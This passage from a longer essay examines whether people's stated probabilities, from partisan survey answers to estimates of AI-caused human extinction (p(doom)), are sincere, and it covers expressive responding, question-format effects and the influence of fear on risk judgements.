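Some of the most extreme political claims are among the most sincere. Berinsky offered to let people finish a survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour that Obama is a Muslim. Bullock and Lenz report that 42% of Republicans who got this offer still endorsed the rumour, compared with 44% of those who did not. Berinsky's list experiment gave an estimate of 37%, which suggests that about 7% of Republicans were cheerleading. Bullock and Lenz doubt some of the assumptions behind both methods. They also estimate that the saved time was worth about $3, more than most payment experiments offered for an answer.

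Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, studied the false claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election. They tried two honesty requests, a list experiment and two "unasked questions", which let people say how much fraud they thought there had been or that electing Joe Biden was the wrong decision. None of the five treatments clearly changed what Republicans said. When asked directly, 55% of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud, and the list experiment gave an estimate of 53%. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out that about a tenth of Republicans were cheerleading. The honesty requests are more informative, because they moved Republicans' average answer by no more than 2% of the scale.

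A sincere answer may still be a guess. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the fraud claim said it was "definitely" true, and half said "probably". Those who said "definitely" mostly gave a similar answer in a later survey.

Graham and Yair let people bet on the future, because paying for correct answers about the fraud claim would not have worked. Many Republicans did not accept the authorities that researchers would have used to decide what was correct. Supporters of the claim were predicting that new evidence would keep Trump in office or return him to it, and everyone would soon see whether it did.

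In November 2020, Graham and Yair asked Republicans who would be president on 21 January. They then let each person choose one of two tickets in a draw for $100, one that could win if Trump was president then and one that could win if Biden was. Without money at stake, 26.6% predicted Trump, but only 20.9% chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who predicted Trump did not choose his ticket. This is the study's only significant evidence of expressive responding among Republicans, but the same people answered twice, so a few may have changed their minds or noticed what the researchers were looking for.

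A larger test in July 2021 avoided this by randomly assigning people to answer with or without money at stake. Rumours were circulating that Trump would be reinstated by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9% of those answering without money said he would be, and 14.5% of those choosing a ticket for a $500 draw bet on it. The similar shares suggest that nearly everyone who predicted his return meant it. A bet on reinstatement tests belief in the fraud claim only indirectly, though, because someone can believe that the election was stolen and still expect the result to stand.

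The same design has since shown little insincerity about the economy. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative, quickly enough to suggest cheerleading. In April and May 2025, Dolan reports, Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. The partisan gap was 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, and the difference was not significant.

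That doesn't prove the whole gap was sincere. In Bullock and colleagues' model, payment has little effect on the answers of people who think the options are about equally likely, and few people have a firm view of next quarter's growth. However, the money did make people work harder. Those who could win it spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look for information, but their answers were still about as far apart.

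In an experiment in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Allcott and colleagues asked Americans how many cases there would be in April. Graham and Yair note that paying for accurate answers had no effect on the difference between Democrats and Republicans, so their early disagreement about the danger was probably genuine.

### Lying, or reasoning conveniently

If payment changes a person's answer, she may have known the truth and said something else when unpaid, which is misreporting. Or she may have worked out her answer on the spot from whatever came to mind, which may have favored her side. Political scientists call this *congenial inference*. For example, a Republican asked about the economy under a Democratic president may forget that her sister has just found a job, because she starts from the thought that the president is doing badly. If she can win a dollar, she may think a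 little longer and remember her sister, but she isn't lying in either case.

Bullock and Lenz add that people may give partisan answers without any partisan wish. A Democrat who knows nothing about inflation under Ronald Reagan but sincerely thinks Republicans manage the economy badly may guess that it rose, because Reagan's party is the best evidence he has.

The 44 studies do little to distinguish misreporting from congenial inference. Both theories predict larger effects among people with strong party loyalties, who have more reason to cheer for their side and more reason to reach convenient conclusions. But treatment reduced the partisan gap by 21% among strong partisans, 27% among weak ones and 17% among people who merely lean towards a party, and these differences are small and in no clear order. Both theories also suggest larger effects among educated people, who are more likely to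 know which answer helps their side. If anything, the effects are slightly smaller among them, at about 4 points of the scale for people with a graduate degree and 6 for those with no more than a high school education. Either both theories are incomplete or these comparisons are too crude to detect the differences they predict.

Experiments on how people reach their answers are more promising. Khanna and Sood told people about the payment only after they had read the question. By then any biased thinking could already have happened, so a change in the answer would be better evidence of misreporting. This works only for the first question in a survey, because afterwards people expect the money. Peterson and Iyengar let people choose which information to consult before they answered, and payment did not change their choices. It might have done so if it made people think more fairly, so the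 result counts against one form of congenial inference and makes misreporting a more likely explanation where payment does narrow the gap. In the 2025 study of the economy, people wrote down their thoughts before predicting, and payment also made little difference to what they wrote.

Another test is whether payment makes people more accurate. Somebody who knows the unemployment rate and misreports it should give the right figure when a researcher pays for it, whereas somebody who is guessing may only make a less partisan guess. Prior and colleagues found that payment improved accuracy in one of their surveys but not in the other, which suggests that much of the change in answers came from people who didn't know the right one.

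If people are misreporting their beliefs, a survey exaggerates how far apart the parties are, and the answers people give when they have a reason to be accurate are a better guide to what they think. This is less clear if they are making congenial inferences. Someone who infers the answer that suits her party in a survey may do the same when she votes, when nobody is paying her to be accurate. Her unpaid answer may therefore be a better guide to her real political judgements than her paid one.

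In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) describe the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters as limited and ambiguous. They argue that when a treatment does change what people say, it is often because the stated facts were interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that hardly changes. Some commentators had found expressive responding reassuring because people who know the truth can still act on it. Malka and Adelman reply that people act on the loyalty instead. That may well be right about behaviour, but people can act like believers without being believers, so measuring what they believe still requires separating belief from behaviour.

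The distinction also matters for p(doom). Suppose a researcher says 40%. If she privately thinks 15%, she has misled people, and asking her to be honest would help. But she may have sincerely arrived at 40% because the frightening arguments came to mind first, and on another day she might have said 20%. In that case asking her to be honest would do little, and it would be more useful to ask her to consider the reasons on the other side.

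### What can be tried on extinction

Nobody can pay for a correct answer about extinction, so researchers would have to pay for accurate forecasts of nearer events, as Graham and Yair did with Trump's return to office. As in that study, the belief they could test would differ from the one they care about. A person might sincerely forecast AI progress over the next two years and still exaggerate what it will lead to.

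Researchers can't check a credence against any record, and hardly any p(doom) is so absurd that they could assume nobody holds it. They could put a statement such as "AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction" into a list experiment, but this would only estimate how many people agree with it, not the probabilities they give, and there may be too few AI safety researchers for a precise estimate.

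Researchers can ask respondents to be honest even when there will be no outcome to score their answers against. A survey could ask a random half of its respondents to set aside their feelings about AI companies and their critics and report only what they believe. If worried people in that half gave lower numbers than those in the other half, and sceptics gave higher ones, some of the original disagreement was probably expressive. If the two halves gave similar answers, the answers might be sincere, or the request might have been too weak. Such requests have had little effect on partisans, so similar answers would be the likelier result even if some people were exaggerating.

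The unasked question is also easy to adapt. Before asking for a probability, a survey could let people say how worried they are, whether they trust the AI companies, or whether governments should slow AI development. Somebody who would have answered "50%" to call for regulation could do so directly and then give a lower number. But a high number might express any of several feelings, and the survey might ask about the wrong one. A question about worry could also bring frightening possibilities to mind and raise an honest person's estimate.

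The sizes of the partisan effects should not be used to correct published figures. The gap between two groups' averages fell by a quarter, which is no reason to multiply anyone's p(doom) by three-quarters. Shifting every estimate by a fixed number of points wouldn't work either. Adding 2 points barely changes an estimate of 50%, but it would multiply the 0.12% estimate from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration more than fifteenfold. Most of the evidence also comes from questions with a handful of response options. For sliders and open-ended questions, which are closer to how people state a p(doom), the average effect is similar but too imprecise to be significant.

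The respondents in these experiments also differ from researchers who publish a p(doom). Most were strangers answering in private for small sums, and a few cents was sometimes enough to change what they said. A researcher's funding, reputation and relationships with colleagues may depend on the number she has published under her own name, which gives her more reason to shade it than an anonymous partisan has. She may also have thought about the question for years, which most respondents had not done with the federal debt, so she is more likely to have a real credence to report.

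The paid "don't know" answers are probably the most useful warning for surveys of the general public about AI. Nearly half of the answers in that experiment disappeared once people could earn a few cents by saying they didn't know, and those questions were about unemployment and wars that had been in the news for years. Far fewer people have formed a view on the probability of extinction, but they will still give a percentage if a survey requires one.

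## How the question's format changes extinction estimates

Asking for a probability of extinction in a different form can change a person's answer enormously, even when nobody has given her a new argument or a new reason to shade it. The clearest example comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute recruited 912 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post on the tournament by Bridget Williams. Their median estimate of the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 was 5%, and their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

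Those answers looked reasonable beside the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The public's estimates fell between the two groups' on both questions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, wondered whether he had learned anything from the specialists that he couldn't have got from random people on the internet.

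The institute then went back to the same people with a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

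With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that took the first figure seriously would treat AI as an emergency, but if it relied on the second, it would probably consider lightning a greater concern.

Rounding can't explain such a large difference. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 15 million would have had to write 0.0000067% in the original survey, and might well have put 1% instead. But at least half of the respondents said 5% or more. The examples only showed them what small probabilities look like and gave no information about nuclear war, pandemics or AI.

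The lower figure isn't obviously the better one. It makes the end of humanity this century less likely than a random baby becoming president, which seems very low for a world with nuclear weapons. Respondents may not have known how to turn "unlikely" into a number. The relative size of their estimates changed less with the format. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage version and 50% in the odds version. A ratio of medians is only a rough measure of AI's share of the risk, but the comparison suggests that people had some view of how AI ranks among the dangers even though they had almost no idea how large the danger is.

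### Odds or examples

The follow-up survey switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show which change lowered the answers. Readers argued about this in the comments on the institute's announcement. One thought the odds were responsible, because people mostly see odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for things like elections. To this commenter, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a one in a thousand chance feels high, although they are the same.

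Another commenter suspected that the examples had lowered the estimates and proposed an experiment to test this. One group would see the same rare events written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and answer with a percentage. Another would see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and answer with odds. The examples would be the likely cause if estimates fell sharply in the first group, and the odds format if they did so in the second, though both might contribute. The experiment should also use new respondents, since people asked the same question again may take this as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

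Karger told 80,000 Hours that the institute tested part of this by surveying the public again with a list that left out the rarest events. Several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that they consider the risk very low. In the second case, a researcher could raise their estimate a hundredfold by removing a few events from the list, without changing anyone's view of AI.

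Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. Karger then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. He acknowledged that one lucky case proves little, but it shows that a comparison can help someone who knows something about the subject and lacks only a sense of scale.

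Researchers can test how a question's format affects accuracy by asking about risks whose frequency they know. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and middling probability. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the difference would persist. Even a method that reliably estimates the risk of dying from a bee sting might not work for extinction, because there are records of deaths from stings and none of human extinctions.

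Ordinary forecasting contests give people little practice at estimating very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 2% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004, and one who said 1 in 30 million gets a penalty of almost zero. The difference would show clearly in their scores only after dozens of such forecasts.

### Round numbers, anchors and "fifty-fifty"

Most people answer a percentage question with a round number. This matters little around 40%, where rounding to the nearest five changes the estimate by a few per cent of its size, but it matters a great deal near zero. Someone who uses only whole numbers has to report both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a million chance as either 0% or 1%, and people who don't want to dismiss a danger altogether will tend to say 1%.

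The scale can also act as an anchor, a number that pulls an estimate towards itself even when it carries no information. Someone looking for a low number between 0 and 100 may choose 5% or 10%, because those look low on that scale. Karger recalled an interview in which journalists asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%. Many people who consider themselves worried about AI give a lower number.

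Other people's estimates can be anchors too. The background material for the XPT listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI experts' first median for extinction was 6%. But the superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%, so the list can't have determined the answers by itself, although it may have influenced the experts more. The experts and the earlier forecasters may also have agreed because they had found the same arguments convincing.

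The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people answer "50%" to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying that they have no idea, rather than to state a probability. Someone who says there is a 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity may therefore think extinction is as likely as survival, or may just mean that it might or might not happen. Researchers can find out by asking everyone who answers 50% which they meant.

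A few respondents who answer 50% because they don't know can distort a survey's average. If nine in ten respondents say 5% and the rest say 50% for this reason, the mean is 9.5%, nearly twice what anyone with an opinion believes, while the median stays at 5%. Surveys about extinction often have means far above their medians. Answers of "fifty-fifty" could be one reason, but a minority who sincerely expect disaster would have the same effect.

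### Different wordings for AI researchers

The respondents in the institute's public survey were not specialists. The best evidence on specialists comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those invited. Each researcher received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

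| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI in general. Yet the researchers who received the question about control gave higher probabilities. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control. No respondent contradicted themselves, since none saw more than one version. The most likely explanation is that "inability to control" gave people a story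 to imagine, and people often judge a specific story more probable than a vague description that includes it.

The median doubled, but that exaggerates the effect because so many people choose round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 49 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The mean, which rose by about a fifth, gives a better idea of how much the wording mattered.

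Adding "within the next 100 years" made even less difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. Researchers who think AI will either destroy humanity fairly soon or not at all should give about the same answer to both versions. Others may have ignored the time limit.

A fourth question, in a different format, asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, not much more than half the mean for the direct question about AI advances. One would expect it to be higher, because respondents took the arrival of such machines for granted and could count other terrible outcomes besides extinction. Perhaps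 people think harder about a large probability when every point they give to catastrophe has to come from another outcome.

Grace and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked when machines would be able to outperform people at every task. A random half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years among people who had named years, and after 34 years among people who had named probabilities. At 20 years, the first group's average was therefore above 50% and the second group's was below it.

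Researchers again gave much later dates when the question was about jobs. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time. This comparison isolates the effect of format less well than the one between years and probabilities, because respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for all occupations. Thinking of difficult cases may have made their forecasts later, much as thinking about lightning may have lowered the public's estimates of extinction. Also, only the instructions for tasks included the assumption that science would continue without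 major disruption.

In each randomised comparison, respondents received one version of the question at random, so both groups should have contained about the same share of frightened people, campaigners and employees with a company to protect. The wish to influence readers may have affected the answers in both groups, but it can't explain the difference between them.

### Would experts' estimates collapse as well?

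The wording effects, 20% on a mean and a factor of two on a date, are tiny compared with a factor of 750,000. But they don't show that experts would resist the larger effect of a change in format, because ESPAI asked for every extinction estimate as a percentage. It didn't give half of the researchers a list of rare events and ask them for odds.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, thought that the change would have affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts had considered the subject before, which left less room for the question to shape their answers, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' own figures give this some support. Their median estimates were 0.074% for extinction through nuclear war and 0.01% through engineered pathogens, so they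 were willing to go far below 1% without prompting.

The commenter who had raised the issue agreed that experts would be affected less than the public, but replied that the effect could still be large. If odds and examples lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000, that would be a far smaller reduction than the public's, but it would still transform the debate. People often cite a median of a few per cent among experts as a reason to take the danger seriously, and they might not cite a median of 1 in 50,000 for that purpose.

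Grace and colleagues also discuss the public survey and think it unlikely that their respondents would give radically lower numbers if they saw examples. They point out that people who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. As their main evidence for the pattern, they report that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, but they also give that group's median for such outcomes as 5%, and the two figures can't both be right. The researchers also acknowledge that people may think more about a danger because they already worry about it. And someone who has discussed AI risk for years has probably done so in percentages, so her estimate may reflect a firm belief or just a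 number she is used to.

People who know a subject well may still struggle to put probabilities on it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get estimates from medical experts for a model of oesophageal cancer. The experts marked their answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, which made them uncomfortable because it gave them so little to go by. When they had to put several estimates on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look nice. Asking them to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics didn't work well either, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and they couldn't imagine so many. These doctors had seen what they were estimating in real patients, whereas AI researchers estimating the chance of extinction have never seen one.

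Experts' estimates would probably fall much less than the public's, because many experts have views about how a catastrophe would happen. Someone who expects AI to take over in the next 30 years won't answer 1 in 30 million just because she has read about lightning. Experts who have barely considered the question could be nearly as easy to sway as the public. At the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds version on superforecasters or experts, so the size of the effect among them is still a guess.

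### People who have no precise number

Suppose a member of the public says 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in another, as the median respondents did. If she has a precise credence, at least one of her answers is off by a factor of more than 700. She probably thinks that extinction through AI is unlikely but has never had a reason to decide how unlikely, so she picked a number that seemed to fit each question. It would be wrong to call this lying, because she had no precise belief to conceal.

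Format effects make it harder to accuse people of lying about p(doom). If a researcher says 20% on a podcast and 5% in a survey, she may have changed her answer to suit one of the audiences, but the difference may also arise because the survey made her divide 100% between five outcomes. An accusation would be stronger if she had given different numbers for the same event, in the same format and at about the same time, and stronger still if she had worked out a detailed estimate beforehand.

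However, vague beliefs also make it easier to shade an answer, as in the model of partisan cheering by Bullock and colleagues. If a campaigner thinks anything from 1% to 30% is reasonable, she can say 30% to alarm people without saying anything she believes to be false. An executive with the same view can say 1%. So a large format effect shows that many people can shade their answers a lot without lying, and is no evidence that they answered without a motive.

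The effect of format also weakens the claim that a survey has measured what people believe. Grace and colleagues regard the similarity of the answers across questions, years and groups of researchers as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The answers are repeatable, with a mean for the basic question of 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. But all of these questions used percentages, so the format could have biased the answers in the same way each time. It is still plausible that most researchers don't dismiss the danger, partly because that conclusion doesn't depend on whether they mean 5% or 0.5%, but the exact median deserves much less trust.

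Researchers could learn more by asking a random half of their respondents for odds and publishing both results, or by asking for the lowest and highest probabilities that a respondent would consider reasonable. Comparisons may also change less with the format than single figures do, as seems to be true of the public's view of AI's share of the total risk. When newspapers report only one format, whoever chooses it has a good deal of influence over what readers think. Citing the same people, a campaigner could truthfully report that the public puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, and a lobbyist that the public puts it at 1 in 30 million.

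## Stated probability as an expression of worry

Someone who says there is a 30% chance that AI will wipe out humanity may have thought about how likely that is. She may also be telling the interviewer how terrible it would be, or how frightened she feels. Being terrible doesn't make an event more likely, so a listener who treated such an answer as a forecast would misunderstand it.

### Judging danger by how it feels

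In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues describe the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by their good or bad feelings about it instead of weighing the reasons. They suggest that people use these feelings to judge probability, much as people judge an event likely because examples of it come to mind easily. People are most tempted to take this shortcut when a question is complicated, such as whether AI will end humanity.

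People tend to think that risky technologies have few benefits and that useful ones have few risks, although a technology can have many of both. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that this tendency was stronger when people had to answer quickly. Telling people that a technology such as nuclear power was more beneficial also made them think it less risky, even though they learned nothing about its dangers. Efendic and colleagues (2022) repeated this part in two larger studies and got similar results, except that hearing about low benefits did not make people think a technology riskier. So someone who loves what AI does for her may well underrate its dangers, but there is weaker evidence that thinking AI less useful makes people overrate them. These experiments asked about "risk", which can mean how likely a harm is or how bad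 it would be, so they don't show that a stated percentage would change in the same way.

People's feelings about a risk can also differ from their estimates of it. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that the two influence each other but respond to different things. Fear depends on how vivid and how near a danger is, while a considered estimate depends more on the evidence. Many people are afraid of flying and calm in a car, although they know that a car crash is more likely. When fear and estimate conflict, people often act on the fear, but those who fear flying can still report that crashes are rare.

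*Category size bias* describes an experiment by Windschitl and Wells that found the same separation between feelings and stated probabilities. People imagined holding three of ten raffle tickets. They felt more confident of winning when seven other people held one ticket each than when one person held all seven, but the arrangement made no difference to the numerical probabilities they gave. Feelings have more room to influence a stated probability of extinction, however, because nobody can calculate it as easily as the 30% chance in the raffle.

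### Poisonous apples and falling bombs

To find out whether severity alone raises estimates, researchers need events that differ in how bad they are but not in how likely they are. Real events are poorly suited to this because the worst ones are usually rare, and people tend to overestimate rare events whether or not they are severe. For example, weather forecasters overestimate the chance of severe storms, but this may be because such storms are rare rather than because they are severe.

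Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the same picture and changing only the story. The picture was a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, too many to count, each representing an apple tree in an orchard. In one story the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit, and in the other their fruit was only sour. Participants estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick an apple from a yellow tree if she chose at random. They saw three grids, in which under 5%, exactly 50% and over 90% of the trees were yellow.

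People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. The paper reports five experiments, and Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), adds two that found no effect. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the differences between people's average estimates that the change in the story explains.

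| Scenario | People analysed | What differed between the stories | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | 0.09 |
| Orchard, exact repeat | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | 0.04 |
| Orchard, new colours and proportions | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | 0.02 |
| Bomb dropped from a plane | 61 | Lands on a city or on empty fields | 0.001 |
| Bomb, with a grid over the map | 110 | Lands on a city or on empty fields | 0.004 |
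| Orchard, always poisonous | 192 | Farmer can or can't protect his daughter | 0.03 |
| Debris from training flights | 205 | Falls on a town or on wasteland | 0.02 |

The statistics in the thesis imply that poison raised the average estimate by about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in each of the next two. These effects are small, given that participants answered in steps of 5 points.

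Harris suspected that the bomb made no difference because the pilot had no choice but to drop it, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. To test this, he told some participants that the farmer wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up a fence, and told others that nothing more could be done. The first group's estimates were about 3 points higher. In the last experiment, severity raised estimates when the air force could still choose another training site but not when it had no alternative. However, a direct test found no significant difference between these two effects, which weakens the evidence from that experiment.

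Harris explains the pattern by how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the farmer hears too low a number, his daughter may die, whereas too high a number only leads him to build an unnecessary fence. It therefore makes sense to err on the high side, but only when somebody can act on the estimate. Harris argues that fear can't explain the results, because people usually fear what they can't control, so fear should have raised the estimates most when the farmer was helpless. That is a fair objection to fear as the cause here, but it applies less to people who are very worried about AI, since a short story about a stranger's orchard probably didn't frighten anyone very much.

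Most people who worry about extinction from AI think somebody could still prevent it, so it resembles the orchard more than the bomb. The orchard's participants could see roughly what the answer was, which left little room for caution to change it. Nobody has such a picture for AI, so the shift could be much larger than 3 points. Suppose a researcher thinks the true chance could be anything from 0% to 40%, with every value equally likely. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, and the harm grows in proportion to the error, her best single number is 20%. If an underestimate is three times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, her best number is 30%, which she thinks has a three-in-four chance of being too high. If it is nine times as bad, she should say 36%. Somebody who was certain of 20% would say 20% in all three cases.

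### Believing the fear or voicing it

A frightened person may state a high probability because fear has raised her credence. Or her credence may be unaffected, and she may use the number to tell people that she is frightened. Her report differs from her credence only in the second case, and she may not consider it a lie if she assumes that everybody uses such numbers this way.

Harris's experiments can't separate a fearful belief from a fearful answer, because participants only gave a number. Some may have thought that 50% of the trees were poisonous and said 55% to be safe. An older experiment shows that people can do something like this. Participants guessed whether they would draw a marked card from a deck, and they guessed "yes" more often when a marked card would win them something. According to Harris, Windschitl and colleagues found support for the view that people knowingly choose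 to make an optimistic guess, though a yes-or-no guess leaves more room for this than a percentage does.

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people made more pessimistic estimates and angry people made more optimistic ones, whether the emotion was a lasting trait or one the experimenters had induced. If the same holds for AI risk, p(doom) estimates would be harder to interpret, because people who are afraid of AI and people who are angry with AI companies might err in opposite directions even while campaigning for the same laws.

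However, the finding has held up only partly. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the experiments with 780 Americans. They found the expected pattern for optimism in general and for positive events, but not for negative events. That failure matters more here than the successes, because extinction is a negative event. There is less support for another theory, proposed by Vosgerau (2010) in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, that people mistake their own arousal for a sign that something will happen. De Molière and Harris (2016) failed to reproduce the results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect.

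People can also overestimate the probability of severe events without feeling afraid. To judge a risky choice, a person may imagine a few possible outcomes. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that a mind with little time should include extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, because missing one could be disastrous. If a researcher then bases her p(doom) on the share of her imagined futures that ended badly, she will overestimate it sincerely and perhaps calmly.

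### What the public says about extinction

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to represent the US adult population. The mean was 26% and the median 15%. The most common answer, however, was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

The median is well above the 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of graduates. Two months before the poll, Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote both reports, asked Americans about extinction using words instead of percentages, in a survey reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). About 66% said extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", and 46% said the same about the next 50 years. The later poll's question covered a longer period, which could explain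 some of the difference, and the percentage scale may also have raised the answers.

Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, and about 68% answered "only a little bit" or not at all. The report doesn't give the correlation between worry and probability, but if half of adults put the chance of extinction at 15% or more and 68% hardly worry, at least 18% must do both. These people can hardly be using a high number to express strong worry, since they report little or none. Loewenstein and colleagues would expect this combination, because a disaster that could come at any time before 2100 is neither near nor vivid. Some of these people may also dread extinction without counting it among the effects of AI that worry them day to day.

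In an online survey in July 2018, 395 Americans estimated the probability of human extinction from any cause. Their median estimates were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. Zero was the most common answer for both shorter periods. The medians are roughly consistent with each other, since a constant risk of 5% a century would be about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. People expressing only dread wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, but each person answered all three questions and could see that a longer period called for a higher number.

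Respondents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 0 to 100. For the 100-year question, the median rating was 65 and the most common was 100. Yet 49 people commented that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. The confidence ratings are hard to take at face value, particularly since two 2017 surveys with identical wording had produced median estimates of 1% and far below 0.001%.

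The 2018 survey did find a correlation between probability and something close to worry. People who gave higher probabilities of extinction wanted the government to make preventing it a higher priority. But the correlations were only 0.18 or 0.19, so differences in one answer accounted for less than 4% of the differences in the other. If people gave high numbers mainly to call for action, the correlations should have been much stronger. However, careless answers would weaken any correlation, and people may want the government to do more about almost everything, whatever probability they give. The result also fits *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010), which argues that people neglect probabilities when they feel strong emotion. Somebody may want the government to prevent extinction because it would be so terrible, whether she thinks the chance is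 1% or 20%.

### Parties and their favourite dangers

Political allegiance can affect which danger people name first. In the American survey from April 2023, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and 4% chose AI. The choices differed strongly by party, and one online commenter suspected that some respondents had picked whatever a good person on their side is supposed to worry about.

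In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. An estimated 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters were more likely to mention climate change than Conservative voters or voters for Reform UK, a party further to the right. Reform voters seemed the most likely to mention AI, although their party's manifesto had raised no concerns about it. The researchers suspect this was because fewer Reform voters had used one of their three answers on climate change, which left room for AI.

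These differences may be expressive, as some partisan answers to factual questions are. But people who sincerely think climate change could end humanity have a good reason to vote for a party that promises to stop it. Respondents gave only a ranking, so a voter who names climate change may still think it has a tiny chance of causing extinction.

American party loyalty is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement about AI. In a July 2026 survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of Independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. But that is a much broader question than one about extinction, and people can express other loyalties, such as to the AI safety movement or the technology industry.

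### When worry and probability rise together

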